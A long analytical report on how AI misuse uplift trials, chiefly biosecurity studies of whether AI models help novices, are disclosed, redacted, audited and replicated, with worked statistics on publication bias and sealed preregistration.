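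The comparison also shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI had used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

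All three researchers behind the comparison had helped write STREAM, the standard they applied, which did not exist when the companies' reports came out. They reduced the risk of unfair scoring by having two people assess most of the benchmarks separately and by letting the companies comment on the results. They also chose unusually detailed reports, so their findings probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was.

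More recent work aims to make results comparable across developers. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group that treats a result as specific to the system tested and the procedure used (NTI, 2026). The system includes the model and its prompts, tools and safeguards. But the group will work only from public information and high-level discussion, so it cannot supply details that developers leave out.

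### Who decides what appears

A developer that runs its own trial chooses the task, the threshold and the wording of the result, and it also sells the product being tested. Anthropic has internal checks on this. For Opus 4, one team tested the model and wrote a report, another team criticised it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the decision. The company shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners, including results it considered too sensitive to publish. These checks may improve the decision, but readers of the system card cannot verify them.

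A developer can still control what is published when outsiders take part in its trial. Deloitte graded the 2025 trial and two contracting firms supplied the participants, but the public account is Anthropic's. For nuclear risks, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models and gives the company only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish.

Independent evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer typically limits their access, information and time. An evaluator may also worry that it won't be invited back if it publishes an embarrassing report, even if its contract guarantees the right to publish. Readers would not be able to tell from the report whether this worry had influenced it.

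Release schedules leave little time for trials as long as Active Site's. Anthropic published cards for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, followed by *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Because the Mythos Preview trials took longer than other tests, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and used automated tests to check that the released version had similar capabilities.

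Developers have other good reasons to be brief. Task descriptions and rubrics may be dangerous to publish. A published test also loses its value if its answers end up in the next model's training data, and details of how testers got the most out of a model could help attackers or competitors. An uplift trial may also be only one of dozens of tests described in a card. In Anthropic's 2025 card, the trial takes up less than two of more than 120 pages.

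None of these reasons for withholding details applies to the size of each group, the definition of "±", whether graders were blinded or the date the company set its threshold. Reporting them would add perhaps four sentences. Publishing the threshold itself is harder to justify because it could show an attacker how capable the developer believes its model is. The developer could still deposit the threshold with an outside body before the trial and publish the date it did so.

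### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

Independent evaluators have responded by setting conditions for their own work. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch of a network of evaluation organisations and a new standard for independent evaluations. SecureBio, a member that helped to write the resulting AEF-1 standard, has published an account of how it follows the rules:

- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and for another without safeguards. If it thinks its access was inadequate, its public report has to mention this.
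- **Money.** It sometimes accepts payment to cover the cost of an assessment, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses whether it received any.
- **Control.** It chooses the methods and writes its own analysis. Developers see the report in advance and can ask for confidential business information to come out, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.
- **Redactions.** If it withholds hazardous or proprietary details, it states whether this materially affects the conclusions.

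SecureBio goes further than the standard by publishing its own report alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that a company can't quote its findings selectively. It did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also publishes corrections and keeps some test questions private so it can detect whether a model has already seen the others.

These are strong commitments, and the rule on unfavourable findings directly addresses the worst danger. But SecureBio still decides which assessments to tell the public about. A short public list of every assessment it starts would prevent it from leaving one out unnoticed. Its rules also cannot require a developer to grant access.

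SecureBio has a conflict of interest because it supplies tests that Anthropic uses and also assesses developers' models. Its policy of disclosing such conflicts matters as much as its rules on funding. The rules cover model assessments generally and do not mention preregistration, so an uplift trial could satisfy them without fixing its primary outcome in advance.

### What the law requires

Disclosure is no longer entirely voluntary. The rules that matter most for the largest developers are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act.

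| Rules | What developers report | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each model's systemic risks, including evaluations and safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary where this is needed to manage the risks | Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding |
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public; a state emergency agency also receives summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
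| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and state authorities | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The Code lists human uplift studies as one of the optional methods for assessing a model. SB 53 doesn't require any particular kind of test. A developer could comply with it by publishing a fair summary of an uplift trial without giving group sizes, a confidence interval or a registered plan. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a company from presenting an inconclusive trial as proof of safety.

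SB 53 also lets developers remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers could treat a hazardous rubric in an uplift report the same way.

Anthropic states in its September 2026 card that its compliance framework covers SB 53 and the EU Code. It also publishes periodic risk reports, each covering all its models. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

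The AI Office is best placed to ask for missing statistics because it receives the fuller report. It is less clear how well outside evaluators can help it. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how independent and qualified evaluators working under the Code should be. If the Office required the group sizes, the individual scores and the date of the threshold for every uplift trial, developers would have to compile them anyway, so publishing them would take little extra work.

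## Which details are withheld as dangerous, and does that distort the record?

Teams that run misuse uplift studies often have good reason to withhold task texts, grading rubrics and chat logs, but seldom have a security reason to withhold group sizes, effect sizes or statistical code. Withholding distorts the record mainly when the amount a team publishes depends on what it found, which the AI industry's guidance allows.

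### Danger, attention and trade secrets

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts information hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail, because learning that something is possible can be enough for a capable person. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out one dangerous possibility among many, which saves an attacker the search even if the facts are already public.

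Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give a precedent for attention hazards in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, where they report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. A headline saying that AI triples novices' success at a dangerous task could do similar harm without any technical detail. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits some citations to hazardous work that is already public, because each one would make the details a little easier to find.

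Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property as an information hazard, although commercial secrecy protects a company from competitors rather than the public from attack. A developer could therefore withhold a commercially valuable test set as an "information hazard" and be right in this broad sense, while readers assumed that the test set was dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates commercial reasons for withholding information from safety reasons, and warns that an exception for hazards can become a pretext for selective openness. Its proposed remedy includes a public log of what researchers have withheld, with a date for reconsidering each decision.

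### What each part of a report would give an attacker

Lewis and colleagues suggest judging information by how much it adds to what is already available, and by whether it supplies the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project. Applied to an uplift study with hazardous tasks, that test gives roughly this ranking:

| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | What the team can usually publish |
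|---|---|---|
| Grading rubric | Correct answers and mistakes to avoid | The scale, the number of graders and how well they agreed |
| Chat logs | The model's dangerous answers and ways round its safeguards | Counts of prompts, refusals and errors |
| Threat scenario | A plan that experts consider workable | The general field and the type of attacker |
| Task text | The steps that experts consider decisive | The type of task, the time limit and a harmless example |
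| Model identity | Which tool to choose | The name and version, after a delay if the model has an unfixed weakness |
| Effect size | Evidence that AI helps, but not how | The overall effect and its interval |
| Statistical code | Nothing, if its labels are neutral | All of it |
| Sample sizes | Nothing | The number of people in each arm |

The rubric is probably the most dangerous document because it is an answer key written by experts. It would be especially useful to novices, who can find plenty of material online but can't tell which of it is right.

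Sample sizes and code reveal almost nothing about the task. The code for Fisher's exact test is the same whether participants are growing cells or writing essays. If a label in the code names a pathogen, the team can change the label.

Publishing a large effect size can create an attention hazard, because attackers may learn from it that AI is worth trying. But anyone with access to a chatbot can try it anyway, and an overall ratio contains no instructions. Results for each step of a hazardous procedure are riskier, since they show where beginners get stuck and where AI helps them succeed. A team can publish the overall effect and withhold the results for each step.

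Summaries can also replace chat logs for many purposes. Hong and colleagues report that people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and that 60% uploaded images, which helps readers judge how seriously participants used the models.

Harmless stand-in tasks avoid most of these problems. Hong and colleagues used unrelated, low-risk materials at each stage, so they could publish their methods in detail, including the pass marks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), treaties and classification rules also limit what researchers can publish about uplift, which is another reason to use such tasks. However, readers then have to judge how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

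### What OpenAI held back in 2024

OpenAI withheld most of the tasks and the full rubric used in its 2024 study, and redacted parts of a sample GPT-4 answer. It published the group sizes, average gains, statistical tests and model version, along with one sample task and a few example grading criteria. All participants signed non-disclosure agreements, so they can't publicly describe the unpublished tasks.

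OpenAI also reported finding more dangerous material online than it had expected, which makes it less likely that the tasks and rubric contained secrets. This does not weaken the case for withholding them, because a list of decisive steps, checked by specialists, would still save an attacker much of the work of searching and sorting.

Because the rubric was redacted, readers can't check whether the completeness scores rewarded people for copying down a chatbot's long answers. The redactions also prevent readers from judging whether the tasks were so easy, or so hard, that AI had little room to make a difference.

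But OpenAI had no security reason to leave out the statistics needed to settle the dispute with Marcus, because those statistics would not have helped anyone plan an attack.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most detailed guidance on what to withhold is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published in March 2025. In the document, an asterisk marks information whose tier may depend on the results.

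| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, participants' background, limitations, models tested\*, task examples\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios\*, in-depth methods, detailed analysis\*, and techniques for getting more out of the model\* |
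| 3 | Those responsible for preventing harm, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data and private datasets |

The tiers are deliberately cautious. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will create no hazard, so it tends to stay restricted when experts disagree. For example, many experts wanted developers to publish their techniques for getting better performance from a model, but the Frontier Model Forum put these in tier 2 because there was no consensus.

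The brief allows public discussion of in-depth methods for most public benchmarks, but says that methods for uplift studies "should remain among trusted networks, or kept private". That restriction is too broad. The Frontier Model Forum itself had a seat on the board that let Hong and colleagues publish very detailed methods for their harmless tasks. A better rule would depend on how dangerous the tasks are, not on whether the study is an uplift trial.

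The brief also doesn't mention group sizes, confidence intervals or preregistration. It puts a study's limitations, including its statistical power, in tier 1 but "detailed analysis" in tier 2, so a developer could argue that a confidence interval belongs in either. Tier 2 also covers methods that are too sensitive or too proprietary to publish, and a developer can follow the brief without telling readers which reason applied.

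Secrecy can expire, which is useful. Developers may share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. The Frontier Model Forum promised to refine the tiers, but in September 2026 its *Publications* page still listed the March 2025 brief as "preliminary" and showed no revised version.

### When the result decides what readers see

Under the brief, if a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may keep most potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level information, such as an overall risk level. Each team that does this may be acting responsibly, but their combined omissions can mislead anyone summarising the field.

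Suppose that ten teams run the same trial of the same model, each with 50 people in an internet arm and 50 in an AI arm. In truth, AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. For simplicity, exactly 5 people succeed in every internet arm, while the number who succeed in the AI arm varies by chance from 6 to 14. A team publishes in full if the AI arm's success rate is less than double the internet arm's. Otherwise it reports only "high risk".

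| | AI-arm successes in each trial | Internet arms | AI arms | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trials published in full | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 20 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 1.5 (0.88 to 2.55) |
| Six trials reported as "high risk" | 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 30 of 300 | 70 of 300 | 2.33 (1.57 to 3.47) |
| All ten trials | | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 2.0 (1.46 to 2.74) |

A reviewer who pools the available numbers will report a ratio of 1.5 and no significant uplift. More trials would make this error worse. If 100 trials came out in the same proportions, the 40 published in full would still give a ratio of 1.5, but the interval would narrow to about 1.27 to 1.77 and exclude the true value of 2.

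This differs from ordinary non-publication because all ten studies are on the public record, so a careful reader would notice six reports of high risk and distrust the pooled figure. But a reviewer can't include a "high risk" label in an average, and the label may also reflect expert judgement or the strength of a model's safeguards.

The rule also prevents outsiders from checking the high-risk results. Two of the six high-risk trials had 10 successes with AI and 5 without it. This gives a one-sided p-value of 0.13, which anyone deciding whether to restrict the model would want to know.

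In biology, withholding details once made an alarming claim hard for outsiders to check. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for security reasons. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the claims that the sequence was different and that the antitoxins failed. Lewis and colleagues point out that the secrecy also limited how many groups could work on a treatment.

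Teams could correct much of the distortion by also publishing the group sizes, the internet arm's result and the threshold for each alarming trial. In the example, readers would then know that at least 10 people succeeded in each of the six hidden AI arms. With the 30 successes in the published trials, the total is at least 90 of 500, so the overall ratio must be at least 1.8. The Frontier Model Forum already considers publishing the human baseline unlikely to increase the risk, but the threshold is more sensitive.

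### The case for treating alarming results differently

An alarming result may help an attacker identify a product that works before its developer has fixed the weakness, whereas a reassuring result suggests that the product isn't worth trying. Reassuring results also need more scrutiny, because a developer may release a model based on them. A finding of high risk should lead to stronger safeguards whether or not outsiders see the data.

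The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts therefore want more openness in every category when a developer makes an "inability safety claim", a claim that its model lacks a certain capability. This is sensible, and some reassuring studies fall well short of it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* records the statistical methods as "none reported" for an eight-participant laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

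The experts also argue that evaluators who make such a claim have already checked that the dangerous capability is absent. This argument is weaker, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and a rubric would help an attacker even if the model had been useless. Evaluators who report reassuring results should publish fuller statistics and more detail about the participants and the model, but not the rubric.

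The danger of alarming results justifies withholding some details, perhaps for a limited time, but rarely the overall effect. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift and published it, along with the names of the main models and the average scores on each test, but left out operational details. They acknowledged that the finding itself created an attention hazard, but argued that concealing it would hinder governance and the development of safeguards. A developer whose own model has an unfixed weakness may be in a harder position, but that only justifies delaying publication.

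Developers' policies don't guarantee even delayed publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer decides what to share and doesn't commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

### Deciding before the results are in

Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle hazardous information before the work produces it. They cite a dispute over two sets of experiments on whether a bird flu virus could spread between mammals. A US advisory board recommended against publication after the researchers had finished the work, and the argument that followed drew attention to the findings that worried people. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that US policy offered only full publication or classification,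 and that classification was impractical because the work had taken place in an open setting. A team that plans ahead can prepare an option between those two.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a disclosure process for a RAND research centre. Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales before, during and after a project, and the scores place the project in one of four risk categories. A high-risk project may go ahead with limits on publishing its methods or data. An independent body oversees the judgements.

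Deciding in advance stops a team from inventing a security reason after an unwelcome result, but it doesn't remove the bias by itself. The ten teams in the example could all have registered their rule beforehand, and the published trials would still have given a ratio of 1.5. To prevent this, the main numbers have to come out whatever they show. For a trial with hazardous tasks, the plan could look like this:

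| Information | If uplift is below the threshold | If uplift reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research question, primary outcome and analysis plan | Public | Public |
| Group sizes, successes in each arm and confidence interval | Public | Public |
| Name and version of the model | Public | Public once the developer has fixed the weakness, and after 12 months at the latest |
| Results for each step | Public in summary | Trusted experts only |
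| Rubric and chat logs | Trusted experts only | Trusted experts only |

A reviewer could then include every trial in a pooled estimate, but might have to wait a year to learn which model an alarming result was about.

A participant might discover a dangerous shortcut that nobody had considered, and the team would need to withhold more than its plan specified. The plan should name an independent person or panel to approve such exceptions, and commit the team to announcing that it has used one.

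*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement that lets a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings but still requires disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. For an uplift trial, this is a very low minimum because it omits everything a reviewer could use in a summary, but it would at least leave a public record that the trial took place.

### What silence gives away

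If everyone knows that teams withhold alarming results, withholding a result suggests that it was alarming. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Suppose 20 of 100 trials produce alarming results, and teams withhold all 20, along with 8 of the other 80 for commercial reasons. Anyone who knows these rates and sees that a result was withheld can estimate a 71% chance (20 out of 28) that it was alarming, compared with 20% for a trial chosen at random.

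Keeping the rule secret would not help for long, because outsiders could learn the pattern. It would also stop honest readers from checking whether a team had followed the rule. Treating every result alike works better. If all teams wait six months before publishing anything, outsiders can't infer from the wait what a team found. But a developer could not then cite a reassuring trial when it launched its model, and if it made an exception for good news, outsiders could again draw conclusions from its silence on other occasions.

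The plan in the table makes success rates public, so readers can still see when a result is alarming. It withholds only details that would help someone act on that result. Readers can therefore infer little from a missing model name beyond what they already know from the success rates, except that the developer may still be working on a fix.

Registering the plan can also create an attention hazard before the trial begins, because it reveals that the study exists and what kind of misuse worries the team. A promise to withhold the results for one named step would show attackers which step experts consider most important. The public version should refer only to "results for each step", and a sealed version can name the steps.

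## Can outsiders check or repeat a study when details are withheld?

Outsiders can check most of an uplift study's calculations without seeing anything hazardous if the team shares a coded record of each participant's results. Repeating the study is much harder because it requires the tasks, the scoring rules and the AI model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Nobody appears to have published a full independent reanalysis or an independent repeat of a misuse uplift study.

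### Three different checks

People use "reproducible" loosely for several things that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps apart:

| Check | What the outsider does | What the outsider needs from the team |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Runs the same analysis on the same data | Each participant's results and the code |
| Robustness | Runs a different, defensible analysis on the same data | Each participant's results and a guide to the variables |
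| Replicability | Asks the same question with new data | The tasks, scoring rules, entry criteria and AI model |

A team that has to withhold its task texts and rubric can still let others rerun and vary its analysis, because only replication requires hazardous material.

Passing one check is little evidence that a study will pass the others. For example, if a result is a fluke but the code has no errors, rerunning the code on the same data will reproduce the result, but a new study will fail to replicate it. Kelly and colleagues report that results on the three checks are almost uncorrelated across studies.

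The main result of a simple trial is easy to reproduce. Anyone can put the success counts that Hong and colleagues report into Fisher's exact test and get their p-value. But nobody can reproduce their pooled estimate of 1.42 from these totals, because it depends on which people succeeded at which tasks.

### How often published results hold up

Three projects in the journal *Nature* in April 2026 measured these rates for social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018.

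Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors of only 24%. Of the papers they could test, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, which meant that every figure came within 15% of the original and every p-value within 0.05. Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with. The breakdown below comes from the accepted manuscript, whose totals are slightly lower:

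| What the analysts had | Papers tested | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | About 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | About 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Only the source data, which they had to prepare themselves | About 40 | 11% | 38% |

Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. But written descriptions of an analysis are often too vague for anyone to rebuild it. Miske and colleagues also found 24 papers whose authors had shared code without data, as Active Site did with its trial. Outsiders can read such code for mistakes but can't run it on the real data. Looking for mistakes is still worthwhile because, according to Kelly and colleagues, about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors.

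*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* found that 34% of reanalyses produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Widening the margin to 0.2 standard deviations raised the share to just 57%. In 34 of the 100 studies, every reanalyst agreed with the original claim, and in 80, more than half did. A single reanalysis that supports a result is therefore only modest reassurance.

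Uplift trials should do somewhat better than this, because random assignment leaves fewer choices to the analyst. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of reanalyses of experiments came within the narrow margin, compared with 28% for observational studies. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its reanalyses, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was almost unchanged. Those reanalysts started from the original authors' data and code, which may have kept them closer to the authors' choices.

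Replication rates were lower. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data, or on existing data not used in the original study. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about six times as many people as detecting one of 0.25, so a team that bases its sample size on the original estimate will often recruit too few.

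These rates may not apply to the best-known misuse trials, by OpenAI, RAND and Active Site, which all reported no significant uplift on their main comparisons. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive findings, which tend to shrink when a study is repeated, and they warn against extending their results to null findings. How often null findings like these would replicate is unknown.

### Where a redacted study stands

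Kelly and colleagues grade a study's openness on four levels, and argue that researchers should make stronger causal claims only as they climb them:

1. **Disclosure.** The researchers state whether they followed each open-science practice, such as registration or data sharing, and how.
2. **Sharing.** They put the plan, data, code and materials where others can get them.
3. **Verification.** An independent party confirms that the material is complete, that the code produces the reported numbers and that the registration predates the data.
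4. **Repeatability.** Outsiders test whether the result is reproducible, robust or replicable. Passing all three tests is the strongest evidence.

Each of the first three levels builds on the one before. Read literally, this means that a team that can't share its rubric never gets past disclosure, even if an auditor has examined every page. It is fairer to grade each part of a study separately. For a trial with hazardous tasks, the result might be:

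| Part of the study | What the team does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis plan | Publishes it before the trial | 3, once someone confirms the date and contents |
| Code and coded results | Publishes both | 4, once outsiders rerun or vary the analysis |
| Task texts and rubric | Shows them only to an auditor | 1 on a literal reading, though the auditor has done most of the work of level 3 |
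| Chat logs | Keeps them private and states this | 1 |

On this reading, Active Site's trial reaches level 2 for its plan and code. Its main results would reach level 4 if outsiders had a coded spreadsheet with 153 rows.

### Sharing results without the dangerous parts

**Harmless substitute tasks** let a team publish everything, but they are somewhat less realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project.

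A published task is also hard to reuse. A team could write two versions of equal difficulty, publish one and keep the other for a repeat study, but it would have to pilot both to show that they are equally difficult.

**Coded outcome data** suit trials whose tasks are too dangerous to publish. The team replaces every task name with a neutral label:

| Participant | Arm | Sessions attended | Task A | Task B | Task C |
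|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | AI | 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 018 | Internet | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a full table of this kind, an outsider can recompute the success rates, drop people who missed sessions or try another test. In a small trial the team should leave out ages and degrees, which could identify someone.

An outsider who receives only results coded as ones and zeros still has to trust the coding. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans needed chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to recount the results of Active Site's cloning task, and they could not have found the problem they did from coded data alone.

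A secure site gives outsiders access to withheld records without releasing them. An approved analyst works on a computer with no internet connection and leaves with only the tables that the site's staff have checked. If that is too risky, the analyst can write code using made-up data with the same columns, and the staff can run it on the real data.

The main weakness is control over who can access the data and which results can be released. A team that approves the analysts who check its own study can exclude critics, and staff can withhold a table because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous. An outside body should therefore make both decisions. It should also admit several analysts because analysts often disagree, although each extra person who reads hazardous logs adds some risk.

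### Who reviews the redactions?

According to Hong and colleagues, experts in biosecurity, virology and national security on Active Site's advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publication before the board authorised it. These experts had also advised on the study's design. Their review is a sensible check on whether a paper is too dangerous to publish, but it does not show whether removing material would mislead readers.

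A board that considers only danger when deciding what to withhold will tend to cut too much, because people will blame it for approving a paper that helps an attacker, but hardly anyone will blame it for a missing confidence interval. The board should also have to decide whether a reader who saw the missing material would reach a different conclusion. It needs a statistician as well as biologists to decide this, and members who helped design the study or who represent its funders should not vote.

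An independent auditor can then publish a statement of what they checked. The statement should be specific, because "An outside expert reviewed this study" could mean anything from reading a summary to rerunning every test. For the invented trial of 80 people, a useful statement would be that the auditor received all 80 results, ran the code, got 4 and 9 successes, found one undisclosed change to the plan and did not read the chat logs. The statement should also name whoever chose and paid the auditor. It should include whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions, as SecureBio's rules already require.

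Even a good auditor works only from what the research team provides, so they won't notice if someone mislabelled a sample in the laboratory. An auditor who hopes for another contract may also soften criticism. A funder could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor instead of leaving the choice to the team, unless the funder has its own stake in the result.

### How to seal a plan

Some plans are too hazardous to publish before a trial, but a team can still prove later that it didn't change the plan by using a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any file into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns both the letters "abc" and a 50-page protocol into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the protocol gives a completely different string. There is no known practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string.

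Sealed preregistration works like this:

1. The team finishes its plan, adds a long random string to the file and keeps an exact copy.
2. Before the first participant starts, it computes the file's hash and publishes the hash in a registry that time-stamps entries.
3. After the trial, it gives the saved file to an auditor.
4. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the registry. A match shows that the file has not changed.
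5. The auditor compares the plan with the study report and publishes any differences, without the hazardous details.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, if the sealed text were only "The primary outcome is success at step 7", anyone could hash that sentence for every step from 1 to 20 and see which version matched. A long plan that follows a public template with only one name missing is equally exposed, since an ordinary computer can test millions of candidates a second. Adding 128 random bits, or about 32 characters, gives roughly 3 × 10^38 possible files for every candidate text, far too many to try.

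The team has to keep the random string secret and the file unchanged. If it loses the string or re-saves the document in a newer format, the hashes won't match and it can no longer prove that the document is the original.

Like private registration, the method fails if a team can seal several plans and reveal only one. The team could seal ten, each with a different primary outcome, and show the auditor whichever gave a significant result, with a matching hash and a genuine time stamp.

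A registry can prevent this by allowing only one seal per trial, listing the trial publicly and numbering any later versions. The entry should include the trial's ethics approval number, to tie the entry to one study. Hong and colleagues print their approval number. The team should also name the registry in its ethics application, because otherwise it could hide spare plans in another registry.

Sealing a plan hides it from honest readers too, so the team should seal as little as possible. The sample size, statistical test and significance threshold are rarely dangerous and can be public from the start. If the team hashes each hazardous part separately, with its own random string, it can later reveal one part without exposing the rest.

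### What stops people from repeating a trial?

**The model may no longer be available.** Nobody can recreate the unfiltered models that Active Site's participants used without the developers' help, and developers retire old models or change them without notice. Paskov and colleagues collected possible solutions from practitioners, including versioned snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model that stay available. But developers have little commercial reason to maintain them, and an unfiltered copy is itself a hazard. A model that anyone can download can't disappear in this way, but it may not be the one that worries regulators.

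**The control group may already use AI.** Paskov and colleagues note that a group without AI is difficult to define because AI tools are now part of everyday work. Even if a team blocks every chatbot, people in a control group with internet access will bring habits they learned from AI and read web pages that AI wrote.

Comparing only the ratios of success rates can make AI look less useful as it improves. If a repeat of the invented trial found success rates of 15% without AI and 30% with it, instead of 10% and 22.5%, the ratio would fall from 2.25 to 2, even though people with AI had become more likely to succeed. Researchers who repeat a study should therefore compare each arm's success rate with the original, as well as the ratios.

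**Repeating a study of novices requires new volunteers.** After eight weeks in the laboratory, most of Active Site's volunteers would have too much experience to take part again. If the original tasks are public, the new volunteers must also not have studied them. Trials with experts have a smaller pool to recruit from.

**Trials are expensive and slow.** Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and a repeat of the same size would be too small. A trial would need about 250 people per arm, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet arm's 6.6% success rate. At the original cost per person, that trial would cost about $6 million.

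In a post for METR, Luca Righetti writes that the real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. For comparison, he estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing AI models, cost $2.9 million. He suggests that AI companies could pool the money, and that a continuous trial could recruit new people as new models appear, which would spread the fixed costs over many comparisons.

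### Is it still a replication if the model has changed?

Tyner and colleagues argue that no replication is exact, and that calling a study a replication means taking the theoretical view that it tests the same claim as the original. They give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A repeat today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim.

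An AI model poses the same problem, and the answer again depends on the claim:

| Claim | What has to stay the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| These particular models help novices with these tasks | Models, tasks and type of participant | The individual participants |
| The best available AI helps novices with these tasks | Tasks and type of participant | The models |
| AI helps novices with laboratory work in general | Type of participant | The models and the tasks |

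If a 2027 trial found that the newest models tripled novices' success, Active Site's result could still be right about the models of 2025. The new finding would contradict only the claim that the 2025 result also applies to later models. Researchers could avoid much of the argument over whether such results conflict by stating in the original plan which claim they are testing and what a repeat study could change.

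A three-arm trial could give one group only the internet, another the old model and the third a new model. Comparing the old-model group with the internet-only group would repeat the original study, and comparing the two model groups would separately measure progress. The trial would need about 50% more participants than one with two arms, and it would be possible only if someone had kept the old model.

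Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, which gave replication rates from 29% to 75%. The most familiar definition, a significant result in the same direction, doesn't work when the original study found nothing significant. Suppose a repeat of Active Site's trial had 10 successes with AI and 5 without it, in arms of the same size. Its one-sided p-value would be about 0.14, so neither trial would show significant uplift, and a careless reader would call the result replicated even though the estimated ratio had moved from 0.79 to almost 2. For null results, researchers should instead compare the estimates and their intervals, and combine the trials if they tested the same claim.

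### Has anyone reanalysed or repeated an uplift study?

The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest to an independent reanalysis of a misuse uplift trial. But it covered one step of one task in one arm, and some of the people involved had helped with the original study. No one appears to have repeated Active Site's trial with new participants.

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on computer-based tests, but this neither confirms nor refutes the laboratory result, because the tasks, participants and outcomes differed. OpenAI's follow-up study on GPT-4o was not independent, and the published account is too short to show whether the tasks and scoring matched those in the 2024 study.

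Outsiders can at least recheck RAND's study and the Los Alamos pilot, because both reports include the results of every team or participant.

Active Site could make its much larger trial equally easy to check by releasing coded results. If the file included how much harmless virus each person produced, outsiders could also apply the original pass mark, which the team lowered after the trial, and see whether the change affected the primary outcome.
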